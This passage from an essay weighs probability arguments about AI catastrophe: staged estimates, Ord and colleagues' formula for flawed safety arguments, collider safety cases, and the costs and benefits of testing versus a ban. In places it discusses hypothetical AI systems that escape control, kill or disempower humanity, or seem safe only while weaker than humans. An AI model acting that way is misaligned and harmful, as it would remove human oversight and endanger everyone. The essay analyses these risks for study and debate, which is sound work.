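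Carlsmith also argued that some arguments split into stages better than others. Some claims require many things to happen. If somebody predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, a forecaster should multiply the probabilities of the stages and get a tiny number. In other cases, one underlying fact drives several stages. If Trump's skill as a campaigner decided the race, a forecaster should make that skill a premise and estimate it. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for such a fact included very fast growth in AI's abilities, general incompetence in civilization's response, and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general".

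Carlsmith accepted one correction of this kind. Soares thought that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very probably be able to disempower humanity permanently, and Carlsmith said he had been considering changing his fifth premise for this reason. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would double his total estimate to about 10%.

Soares also suggested building a staged argument for *survival* and comparing the two. Perhaps humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take the danger seriously and respond competently. A modest person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three conditions. If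 survival is certain when all three hold and has even a 20% chance otherwise, the total rises to 38%.

Both products can be right as lower bounds. The chance of catastrophe is then at least 5% and the chance of survival at least 22.5%, which leaves 72.5% for futures on neither list. The chance of catastrophe could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 77.5%. Someone who has seen only one list could easily mistake its product for the total probability of that outcome.

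### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6% estimate

The same dispute came up again when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five ways in which humanity might escape, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents (10%).
- Present-day training methods are enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment (70%).
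- More sophisticated methods succeed where those failed (70%).
- An AI does something alarming before it is fully capable, and people shut it down (60%).
- A superintelligence turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He described himself as a "rosy optimist" and still thought running such a risk was insane.

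Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which quotes Bentham's Bulldog's response to the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog said that he had conditioned each stage on the others, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He also thought his case was unlike Silver's, because if Trump survived three stages he would very likely survive the others, but a misaligned AI might still fail to kill everyone.

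Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. The most convincing example is in the third stage, where Bentham's Bulldog was hopeful partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the behavior its trainers want. But reinforcement learning is a large part of present-day training, and the third stage only matters if present-day training has already failed. Harms found several other reasons for hope that Bentham's Bulldog had counted twice in this way.

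Harms also asked why the second and third stages were separate. Together they imply a 91% chance that some method works. If Bentham's Bulldog would have said 91% when asked directly, splitting the question didn't change his estimate. If he would have said 70%, the risk is 8.6%, more than three times his estimate. This seems a fair test, and any forecaster can try it by merging two stages and checking whether the combined number still looks right.

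The stages also leave out some routes to catastrophe. People could use an obedient superintelligence to do something terrible, a risk Bentham's Bulldog had mentioned separately and put at about 8%. Harms added that one rogue system might do enough damage even if nearly all the others were safe, and that humans might lose control gradually as they competed to keep up. He also objected to the first stage, the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. The book's thesis is about what happens *if* someone does, so that chance is no evidence against it. Removing the stage raises the estimate only from 2.6% to 2.9%, but an estimate that counts a worldwide ban as a reason for optimism can't be used to argue that a ban is unnecessary.

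These corrections could multiply the estimate several times over and still leave it far below the book's level of confidence. Reaching 90% over five stages requires an average of about 98% for each. Bentham's Bulldog is right that this is a lot to ask, and an advocate needs either strong evidence at every stage or a good argument that the stages are strongly correlated. A low estimate is also less unusual than Harms suggested when he called Bentham's Bulldog more confident of survival than the average expert. One reader, commenting on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, cited a large survey of AI experts with a median of 5%, which isn't far from 2.6%.

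### When the advocate multiplies

Harms included an example that weakens his own side's case. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A forecaster who knows nothing special about 2093 gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year, which sounds reasonable. Doing the same for every year produces a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about AI.

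A dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the doubter Simplicia, applies this objection to the advocates' main argument. Doomimir says that an AI which seems safe while it's weaker than humans may be deadly once it's stronger and nobody can correct it. If two dozen things change between those two periods, he argues, even developers who anticipate three-quarters of them will miss the rest, and some of their solutions will fail on the first try.

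Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Something with a 90% chance of success can be described as 24 things that must all go right. A person who gives each one a seemingly generous 95% and treats them as independent will conclude that the overall chance is only 29%. To get back to 90%, they would have to give each one 99.6%. Simplicia points out that the same method could have "proved" that nobody would ever build a program that makes attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition, and color right as separate problems. But these problems aren't independent, and such programs exist.

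The question is fair, though Doomimir calls it stupid, and Kendiukhov needs to answer it too. He also assumes that his problems are independent. He gets an 88% chance of disaster by multiplying together a mid-range 90% chance of overcoming each of twenty obstacles. If one good method of controlling what an AI wants would deal with most of them together, the real chance of disaster could be far lower. A skeptic who objects to this assumption should be equally suspicious of five tidy ways to escape disaster, and an advocate who dismissed Silver's six stages can't simply assume that the twenty obstacles avoid the same problem.

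An advocate can reasonably reply that imagining earlier successes doesn't always make later ones more likely. Suppose a company has dealt with ten problems in its AI systems, but each time only after the problem had done some damage. Its record is a reason to think it's good at repairs, but much less reason to expect it to prevent an eleventh problem when it has only one chance, and may even be a reason to expect failure. If the company had prevented all ten before they did any damage, its record would be much more reassuring.

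## What is left of a risk when the argument for it fails

Ben, who turned back on the frozen lake, was wrong about why ice creaks, but the ice was still thin. When an argument for a risk is mistaken, the likelihood of its conclusion depends on the rest of the evidence, and the risk may still be alarming. To estimate the risk, a reader has to ask how likely the argument is to be sound, and how likely the conclusion would be if it isn't.

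Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked this out for the opposite case, in which scientists argue that something is safe. Imagine that a team of experts puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is really the chance of a catastrophe *if the experts' argument is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability a reader wants is:

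$$P(X) = P(A) \times P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not } A) \times P(X \mid \text{not } A)$$

An argument counts as sound here if it contains no serious error, even when its conclusion is only a probability.

In their example, the argument looks so solid that a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks the chance of catastrophe would still be only one in a thousand if it were. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then about one in a million, so the experts' estimate of one in a billion hardly matters. The reader's estimate should be a thousand times higher than the experts'. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the argument would be a much better explanation than extremely bad luck.

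A one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed is a generous figure for a scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers never need retracting. High stakes don't prevent such errors. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

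The paper acknowledges that it could be wrong too. But even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the experts' estimate of one in a billion at face value, the other 10% is enough to raise the risk to about one in ten million.

### The collider's safety case

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the risk from particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays, high-energy particles from space, constantly cause similar collisions, many of them far more violent, and have not destroyed the Moon.

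An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the chance of producing dangerous strange matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far higher than two in a billion. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument: nobody is around to observe a planet that has been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They repaired the argument and got an even lower figure, under one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion was probably true even though their argument for it was flawed.

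At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, most of the worry was about black holes. Physicists had generally assumed that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once, through a process predicted by Stephen Hawking. But two of them had proposed using colliders to *test* that prediction, which made critics wonder how anyone could rely on it. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety case with fallbacks:

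1. Several different physical theories imply that such black holes decay quickly.
2. If they don't decay, they probably can't shed their electric charge. Ordinary matter would then have trapped the ones that cosmic rays create, and the Earth would have been in danger long ago. Only neutral ones could fly harmlessly through the planet when cosmic rays make them and yet stay inside it when a collider makes them more slowly.
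3. If they are stable and neutral after all, they might grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. If they grow faster than that, they would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, much sooner than astronomers observe.

Kendiukhov credited *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with this sort of resilience, but Giddings and Mangano showed which argument still holds when another fails. Their third argument relies on the observed ages of stars and would hold even if Hawking was wrong that black holes evaporate. A deep enough mistake about gravity might still defeat all three.

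Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk and gave no probability. Mangano did mention a probability of less than 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No one can really believe a disaster is that unlikely unless they are almost infinitely sure that the physicists made no relevant mistake.

In a less extreme example from Ord and colleagues, society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the second half of the formula would then have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

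A flaw in the safety case wouldn't by itself make the collider dangerous, because there would also have to be some physical mechanism by which it could destroy the planet. Ord and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why their formula doesn't forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which a falling pencil could end the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. People had proposed mechanisms for the collider, but the formula doesn't show how much weight to give them.

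### An argument for danger

Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument lower a very high risk estimate just as they raise a very low one.

Suppose a reader thinks the risk is 90% if the book's argument is sound, and 2% from other considerations if it isn't. She gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound, so her total is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 2%, or about 28%. If she gave it a 5% chance, her total would be about 6%. The table compares her with a reader who thinks a 20% risk would remain if the argument failed.

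| Chance that the argument is sound | Total risk if 2% remains | Total risk if 20% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 69% |
| 30% | 28% | 41% |
| 5% | 6% | 24% |
| 0% | 2% | 20% |

The risk that remains if the argument fails matters a great deal to people who find the argument unconvincing, but hardly matters to people who find it fairly convincing. When the argument has a 5% chance of being sound, the second reader's total is nearly four times the first reader's.

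By the same formula, if the reader at 28% finds a fatal mistake in the argument, she should lower her estimate to 2%, because 27 of her 28 percentage points came from the chance that the argument was sound. The conclusion may still be true, but that doesn't justify staying at 28%.

### Where the remainder comes from

Historical estimates of the remaining risk depend on which cases are counted. Scott Alexander gives two examples in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But a more intelligent species has also succeeded its ancestor a dozen or so times, from australopithecus onwards, and by Alexander's account it wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests about 100%. LessWrong users call this kind of dispute "reference class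 tennis" and advise against it.

Small adjustments don't bring the two estimates much closer. Laplace's rule, a standard way to avoid concluding that something is impossible because it has never happened, puts the risk at about 1% based on no disasters in a hundred inventions and 93% based on a dozen extinctions out of a dozen. Neither comparison is close, because few of the hundred inventions could have outwitted their inventors and no australopithecus designed *Homo habilis*.

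Expert estimates of the risk usually already reflect what the experts made of the argument, so a reader who rejects it shouldn't adopt those estimates unchanged. Alexander mentions a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5–10%. If researchers say 8%, and half of that comes from finding the argument partly convincing, then a reader who has concluded that the argument is unsound should subtract that half.

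That leaves the general idea that minds more capable than ours are dangerous. A reader of Astral Codex Ten claimed that everything known about nature shows more intelligent species easily dominating less intelligent ones. Another replied that humans are the only example, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but couldn't easily get rid of them, and mice couldn't easily get rid of lizards either. This second reader thinks human intelligence differs in kind from that of other animals, and that an AI with humanlike intelligence might be no more dangerous than the most powerful humans. The reply seems right about nature. But humans are also the only species that does science and builds machines, and AI companies are trying to reproduce those abilities. One relevant example is enough to keep a careful person from putting the risk at 0.1%, though not enough to get them to 50%.

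### Uncertainty is not safety

Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who rejected this whole way of proceeding. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody at the start of printing foresaw what it would bring, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring either. The right response to predictions of catastrophe is therefore "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He thought that arguing about such futures makes people gloomier the longer they do it, because destruction is so easy to describe and it's so hard to see how a complicated future would hang together. (He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some.)

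Alexander used the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it'll be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. No sensible person would relax just because nobody knew what was going to happen.

Alexander then looked for a better version of Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that people should keep a low base rate until they have a strong reason to change it, but there is no agreed base rate for starships or for superintelligence. He might mean that death is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but inventing a hundred more things for aliens to want doesn't make the ship any safer. Or he might mean that a claim without proof gets a probability of zero. Alexander compared this to doctors early in the coronavirus outbreak who said there was "no evidence"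 of spread between humans before anyone had studied it.

Cowen called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored Cowen's critical point, that all this is happening anyway, as well as competition with China and "Knightian" uncertainty, which can't be quantified.

Cowen's complaint is fair. His original post said that the stable world Americans were used to was ending with or without AI, so people had to choose among uncertain futures and might as well get some benefits. This argument for going ahead doesn't require everything to be fine. But Cowen also called extinction "a distant possibility", and radical agnosticism can't support that claim. Catastrophe can be likely even if every specific scenario is unlikely. If there are a hundred scenarios with a 1% chance each, and everyone dies in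 sixty of them, the risk of extinction is 60%.

Alexander also overreached a little when he said that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone who applied this rule to extinction by AI, by an engineered virus and by an asteroid would give three incompatible outcomes a combined probability of 150%. He didn't use the rule for his own estimate of 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question.

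Cowen's remark about gloom deserves more attention than it got. If destruction is always easier to describe, people will come up with vivid arguments for catastrophe whether or not one is coming, so a reader can learn very little from the number of such arguments.

### Bad arguments and weak arguments

Logan Zoellner develops a similar suspicion in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. The bad arguments, he writes, are long lists of claims, most without evidence and some obviously wrong. His main example is Yudkowsky's well-known list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. The weak arguments are that AI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AI could therefore doom everyone. Zoellner ignores the bad arguments and counts all the weak ones together as one bit of evidence.

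A bit measures how strongly evidence favors a claim. It is calculated from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it's false. A ratio of 2 is one bit, and it doubles the odds. Zoellner started from the 13% chance that Manifold, a forecasting site, gave to AI wiping out humanity before 2100. As odds, 13% is 13 to 87. Doubling them gives 26 to 87, which is 26 out of 113, or 23%.

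Zoellner wrote 30%. He may have divided 26 by 87, which gives odds of 0.30, and read the result as a probability. Moving from 13% to 30% would take about one and a half bits of evidence. The error doesn't weaken his dilemma, and correcting it brings his figure closer to the 2–20% range he gives as his own view.

Commenters also objected to the 13%, because a market on extinction can only pay people who bet against it. Nobody would be alive to collect on the other side. Zoellner answered that surveys give similar numbers.

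He wanted a strong argument to fit into a sentence or two, with every claim either self-evident or backed by evidence, because each further step is another chance to be wrong. One commenter replied that the length of an argument depends mostly on what the listener already accepts. Many claims in a long argument also only clarify which argument is being made, so the conclusion doesn't depend on their being true. The same commenter offered a short argument: nobody knows how to give today's kind of AI any particular values, and most of the people building it don't regard this as a real problem, so a superintelligence won't have values friendly to humans.

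Another commenter objected that unstated premises still count. The short argument assumes that AIs will be driven by values, that there is a coherent set of human values for theirs to match, and that a mismatch would be deadly. An argument that states two premises can therefore depend on five, and leaving out the other three shortens it without making it more probable. Zoellner's own model of a good argument also relies on an unstated premise. He says nuclear power can never be cheaper than other power because regulators demand that it be as safe as possible, which assumes that regulation accounts for most of the cost.

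Zoellner seems right that an argument with very few premises, stated or unstated, can usually support only a modest conclusion, such as that AI might be dangerous. Arguing for near-certain extinction takes more claims, and each one needs support. But Zoellner's dilemma leaves out arguments with many well-supported steps. Giddings and Mangano needed a long technical paper to show that black holes from the collider wouldn't destroy the Earth, and a reader who ignored it because of its length would have missed the best evidence available.

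Other critics ask for better evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* neither states its premises clearly nor offers a testable theory. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026) calls for results that withstand wide scrutiny and replication. Nobody can replicate the arrival of the first superintelligence, so this standard would rule out every direct argument about it, including the reassuring ones. The standard is reasonable for individual steps in an argument, though, such as a claim about how training affects an AI's preferences.

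The most interesting reply to Zoellner accepted his verdict on the arguments for doom but said that the arguments for survival were just as bad. On this view, the debate was like arguing, before the engine was invented, about whether people could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour, when the answer depends on the engineering and the pilot. The commenter started from about 50% for lack of evidence either way. Zoellner said that he could match any list of a hundred worries with a hundred reasons for optimism. Perhaps he could, but if the lists cancel out, he is left with his prior, and the dispute over what that prior should be starts again.

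### General and specific arguments

A woman comes home and smells gas. Her neighbor, who knows a bit about boilers, says the valve on hers has failed and the house will blow up tonight. An engineer checks the valve and finds nothing wrong with it. The neighbor was wrong about the valve, but the kitchen still smells of gas, so there may be a leak somewhere else.

Arguments about AI risk can be specific or general. A specific argument describes how the disaster happens, including what kind of system causes it, how that system was trained, what it prefers, and whose control it escapes. A general argument might claim only that people may build systems more capable than themselves this century, and that this could go badly wrong in ways nobody has foreseen. The general conclusion is at least as probable as any specific story it covers, because it is true if any of those stories is true. So when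 critics show that experts disagree about which scenario is plausible, they weaken the specific arguments but may not weaken the general one.

The drawback of the general argument is that it offers little guidance. The smell of gas is a reason to open the windows and call someone, but not to replace the valve. Similarly, someone who accepts only that AI could go badly wrong might reasonably worry most about its use by armies, and would not yet have a reason to work on the preferences of superintelligent machines.

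Critics often accuse advocates of exploiting the difference. They say that an advocate who is challenged defends the modest claim that AI could be very dangerous and, once the challenger has gone, returns to saying that everyone will die. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a kind of castle whose defenders retreated from the courtyard (the bailey) to a fortified mound (the motte) during an attack and returned afterwards.

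Kendiukhov's post is open to this charge. He maintained that the title claim "still holds true" with over 95% of the arguments gone, but he also wrote that a non-negligible probability of disaster is enough to justify the policy, given the stakes. The second claim is much weaker. A remaining risk of 6% might matter enormously for policy, but it doesn't support a title that says everyone dies. An advocate can honestly hold both claims without presenting evidence for the weaker one as evidence for the stronger. A skeptic can check by asking what probability the advocate is defending.

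### When a failed argument counts against its conclusion

Most bad arguments provide almost no evidence about whether their conclusions are true. If someone says that the town bridge is about to collapse because its length in feet is an unlucky number, nobody should feel safer about the bridge, because some people would make claims like this whatever condition it was in.

Now suppose a group of residents wants the bridge closed. They hire the best structural engineers in the country, give them the drawings and inspection records, and allow them a year to make the case. The engineers come back with only a misplaced decimal point and some rust. This *is* reassuring, because if the bridge were unsafe, they would probably have found stronger evidence.

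The likelihood ratio measures how much the engineers' failure to make a good case should reassure a resident. Suppose she began with a 20% credence that the bridge was unsafe. She thinks the engineers had an 80% chance of making a good case if it was unsafe, and a 20% chance of making one that only seemed good if it was safe. Their failure was then four times as likely if the bridge was safe as if it was unsafe, so her credence should fall to about 6%. If the engineers had seen only the outside of the bridge, those chances might have been 30% and 10%, and their failure would lower her credence only to about 16%.

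The best advocates of the case for AI catastrophe are capable people who have worked on it for many years, and Yudkowsky and Soares had a whole book in which to make it. If the book's arguments are as poor as its harshest critics think, that should count as some evidence against the conclusion, but less than those critics might like. A book for the general public isn't necessarily where the best version of an argument appears, and good evidence about machines that don't exist yet would be hard to get even if the danger were real. One commenter on Zoellner's post added that some of the best arguments amount to instructions for building a dangerous AI, so the people who know them keep quiet. That may be so, but an argument that nobody will share can't raise anyone else's credence by much, and advocates for any conclusion could make the same excuse.

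The test also applies to reassurance. Companies that want to build a superintelligence have more money and better access to the systems than any critic, and a strong reason to show that it would be safe. If their best safety case falls well short of what two physicists produced for the collider, that should raise a reader's estimate of the risk.

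## From a possible catastrophe to a drastic policy

Kendiukhov thinks that when the stakes are astronomical, a "non-negligible" probability of catastrophe is enough to justify shutting down AI development. He was therefore puzzled that people who give the title claim a substantial probability still resist a shutdown.

He is right that people don't need to be certain of a danger before they guard against it. They fit smoke alarms in houses that will almost certainly never burn down. But a smoke alarm is worth buying partly because it is cheap and it works. Digging a moat around the house would cost far more and wouldn't protect anyone from a kitchen fire.

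### Cost and effect

Let $p_0$ be the probability of catastrophe without a policy, $p_1$ the probability with it, $L$ the loss if the catastrophe happens, and $C$ the policy's cost. A government that wants the best result on average should adopt the policy if:

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L > C$$

Kendiukhov's argument is about $p_0$ and $L$. The rule also depends on the cost and, above all, on the *fall* in probability, which may be much smaller than the probability itself.

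Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%. If we price each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion, and removing one percentage point of risk is worth $80 trillion. (These figures are invented, and some people will object to pricing lives at all.) One policy requires developers to submit their most advanced systems to outside testing. Another bans advanced AI worldwide for twenty years, though some developers evade it.

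| Policy | Risk | Value of the fall in risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 5% to 4% | $80 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Twenty-year ban | 5% to 3% | $160 trillion | $300 trillion |

The ban removes twice as much risk as the testing but still isn't worth adopting. It would be if better enforcement brought the risk down to 1%, or if the risk started at 50% and the ban cut it to 30%. So a person can accept the 5% estimate, support the testing and oppose the ban without contradicting themselves, which partly solves Kendiukhov's puzzle.

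He could reply that $8,000 trillion is far too low, because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. If the loss is a thousand times larger, the ban is easily worth its cost. But the expected harm is also a thousand times larger if the ban turns out to *raise* the risk by a tenth of a point. Higher stakes therefore make a policy's effect on the risk matter more relative to its cost.

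### Pascal's mugging

A rule that multiplies probabilities by losses has a well-known problem, which Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with an enormous number of happy days. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger raises the promised number until even a minuscule chance of getting it outweighs the wallet. Critics say that the case for drastic action on AI works in the same way, because a large enough loss can justify such action however small the probability.

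Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, answers in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the probabilities aren't tiny. He points to a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the level of extinction. He adds that we don't have to treat the loss as infinite, because advanced AI could do finite but unacceptable damage. Deciding what to do about AI is then an ordinary decision under risk.

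This is a good answer for anyone who accepts the 5%. It's less useful to an advocate who says nearly all the arguments could fail, because that advocate has to show that the probability left after they fail isn't tiny. Kendiukhov's argument avoids being a mugging only if that probability is "non-negligible", and he doesn't say what number would qualify.

A 5% danger doesn't make every response to it worth trying, because the problem can also return when a response lowers the risk by only a tiny amount. Take the larger loss, a thousand times $8,000 trillion, and suppose that signing a petition lowers the risk by one part in a trillion. By the rule, the signature is worth $8 million. But nobody can estimate a signature's effect that precisely, or rule out that it slightly raises the risk by antagonizing a senator.

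### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. Bengio accepts this and says the pros and cons must be weighed against each other. If AI could quickly double life expectancy but might also kill everyone, he would accept a slightly later cure for cancer so that people could use the time to learn to control the risk.

The objection looks stronger after counting the deaths during a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a twenty-year delay would result in 600 million preventable deaths, equal to 7.5% of the people now alive. To break even, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 7.5 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is only 5%. If the AI would prevent only one death in twenty, a reduction of 0.75 points would be enough. But an advocate can't easily assume the benefits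 are that small, since an AI capable of defeating all of humanity could probably also advance medicine a great deal.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had argued that delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction. If future people count as much as present ones, a delay of some years loses a tiny fraction of a future that may last for millions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that, on a utilitarian view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument works, but it adds a premise about value. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive can agree with Bostrom on every fact and still reject the delay.

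### A policy has premises too

The most serious objection is that the policy might increase the danger. Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks it would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a slowdown but also thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be very dangerous. Both men therefore need to know how a slowdown would affect which country leads.

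Suppose there is a 60% chance that everyone obeys a ban, which lowers the risk from 5% to 2%, and a 40% chance that only the careful developers obey it, which leaves only careless ones working and raises the risk to 10%. The average risk is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.2%. The ban probably works, but it still raises the average risk slightly. If the chance that everyone obeys is 70%, the average falls to 4.4%.

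Bengio offers reasons to be more hopeful about treaties. An AI that escaped control wouldn't be confined by national borders, so rival governments share an interest in preventing that. Very few companies make the advanced chips needed to train the most capable systems, and governments could require chips that run only approved code. He concedes that this could fail if somebody finds a much cheaper way to train AI, so he wants several layers of protection. These sensible points might well move a reader from 60% to 70%. But they are claims about factories, inspectors and diplomats, so a person could be right about everything in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about what an AI would want and still be wrong about all of them.

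Amodei's argument has two such conditions. TechRadar quotes him as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down provided that time and if developers used it to make AI safer. A worldwide shutdown depends on more conditions: the main powers have to join, inspectors have to be able to detect violations, nobody more reckless can take the lead, researchers have to make progress in the meantime, and governments have to lift the ban at the right time.

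"Even if I am mostly wrong" doesn't protect any of this. Kendiukhov's point that one unsolved problem is enough for disaster also counts against the shutdown, where one missing condition may be enough for failure. As with the five steps to catastrophe, an 80% chance for each of these five conditions leaves only a 33% chance of all of them. (The same cautions about multiplying apply. Governments determined enough to sign such a treaty would probably also pay for inspectors, and a partial success might still help.)

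Kendiukhov anticipated part of this. He wrote that people often call a shutdown unrealistic, but that a policy's feasibility and its desirability are separate questions. That's true, and someone can coherently say that the world would be better off if everybody stopped. But governments can only choose to try to make everybody stop, and the expected result of trying depends on how likely the attempt is to fail and what happens if it does.

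### Who has to prove what

Bengio thinks much of this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Companies are racing to build systems smarter than people, and nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend. Given this and the stakes, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. In his experience, people who say this mostly offer intuitions, and none can supply a method that would demonstrably control even present systems. Skeptics tend to answer that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the burden lies with whoever makes it.

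Bengio has the stronger argument on whether to worry. Worrying takes little effort, extinction is permanent, and an argument that AI is *probably* safe doesn't justify ignoring the risk. But refuting the claim that there is nothing to worry about doesn't establish that we should shut down all AI development. Many policies fall between those two positions, and Bengio's own list consists of research, regulation and treaties.

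The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best answer to the stronger version, in which anyone who opposes a precaution has to prove that the danger isn't real. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids every option, because precautions carry risks of their own. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, for example, might need an inspectorate with enormous powers, which a government could abuse to make itself impossible to remove. The ban's supporters would have to prove that this inspectorate is safe, just as its opponents would have to prove that AI is safe. Neither side can do it, so the principle can't help us choose.

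The decision rule sets the burden of proof without favoring either side. A policy is worth adopting if it lowers the risk by more than its cost divided by the loss. In the example with the $8,000 trillion loss, the testing has to lower the risk by more than 0.06 percentage points and the ban by more than 3.75. Courts similarly require much less evidence to authorize a search than to convict. A reader who finds the case for AI risk suggestive but unproven may have enough evidence to support the testing but far too little to support the ban.

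### Agreeing without the same reasons

The thresholds also help explain how people who disagree about the danger can support the same policy. Suppose one official puts the risk at 2% and another at 50%, and both think testing would remove a fifth of the risk and a ban two-fifths. By the first official's estimate, testing removes 0.4 percentage points, which is more than enough to justify it, but a ban removes 0.8, which is too little to justify a ban. By the second official's estimate, both policies are well worth having. Both officials can therefore vote for testing without discussing whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

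In a 1995 article about how judges decide cases, Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. For example, two people can agree to protect an endangered species although one thinks humans have duties to nature and the other hopes the species will yield a medicine. He distinguished this from agreement on a principle but not on how to apply it, as when everyone favors equality but disagrees about what it requires in a particular case.

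Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Researchers concerned about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and researchers concerned about much more advanced systems often treated each other as rivals. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies both had reason to want, such as protecting the integrity of public debate, while keeping their separate views of what matters most. Bengio makes a similar appeal to people who have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it distracts from human rights violations today. He replies that both camps want governments to oversee AI and should stop fighting each other.

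### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, also signed. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them.

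The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how AI would cause extinction, and it proposes no measures. People who put the risk at 1% or at 90% could sign it, so a long list of names shows that many experts take the risk seriously, but not how likely they think it is. In Sunstein's terms, signing it is closer to agreeing on a principle than to agreeing on what to do.

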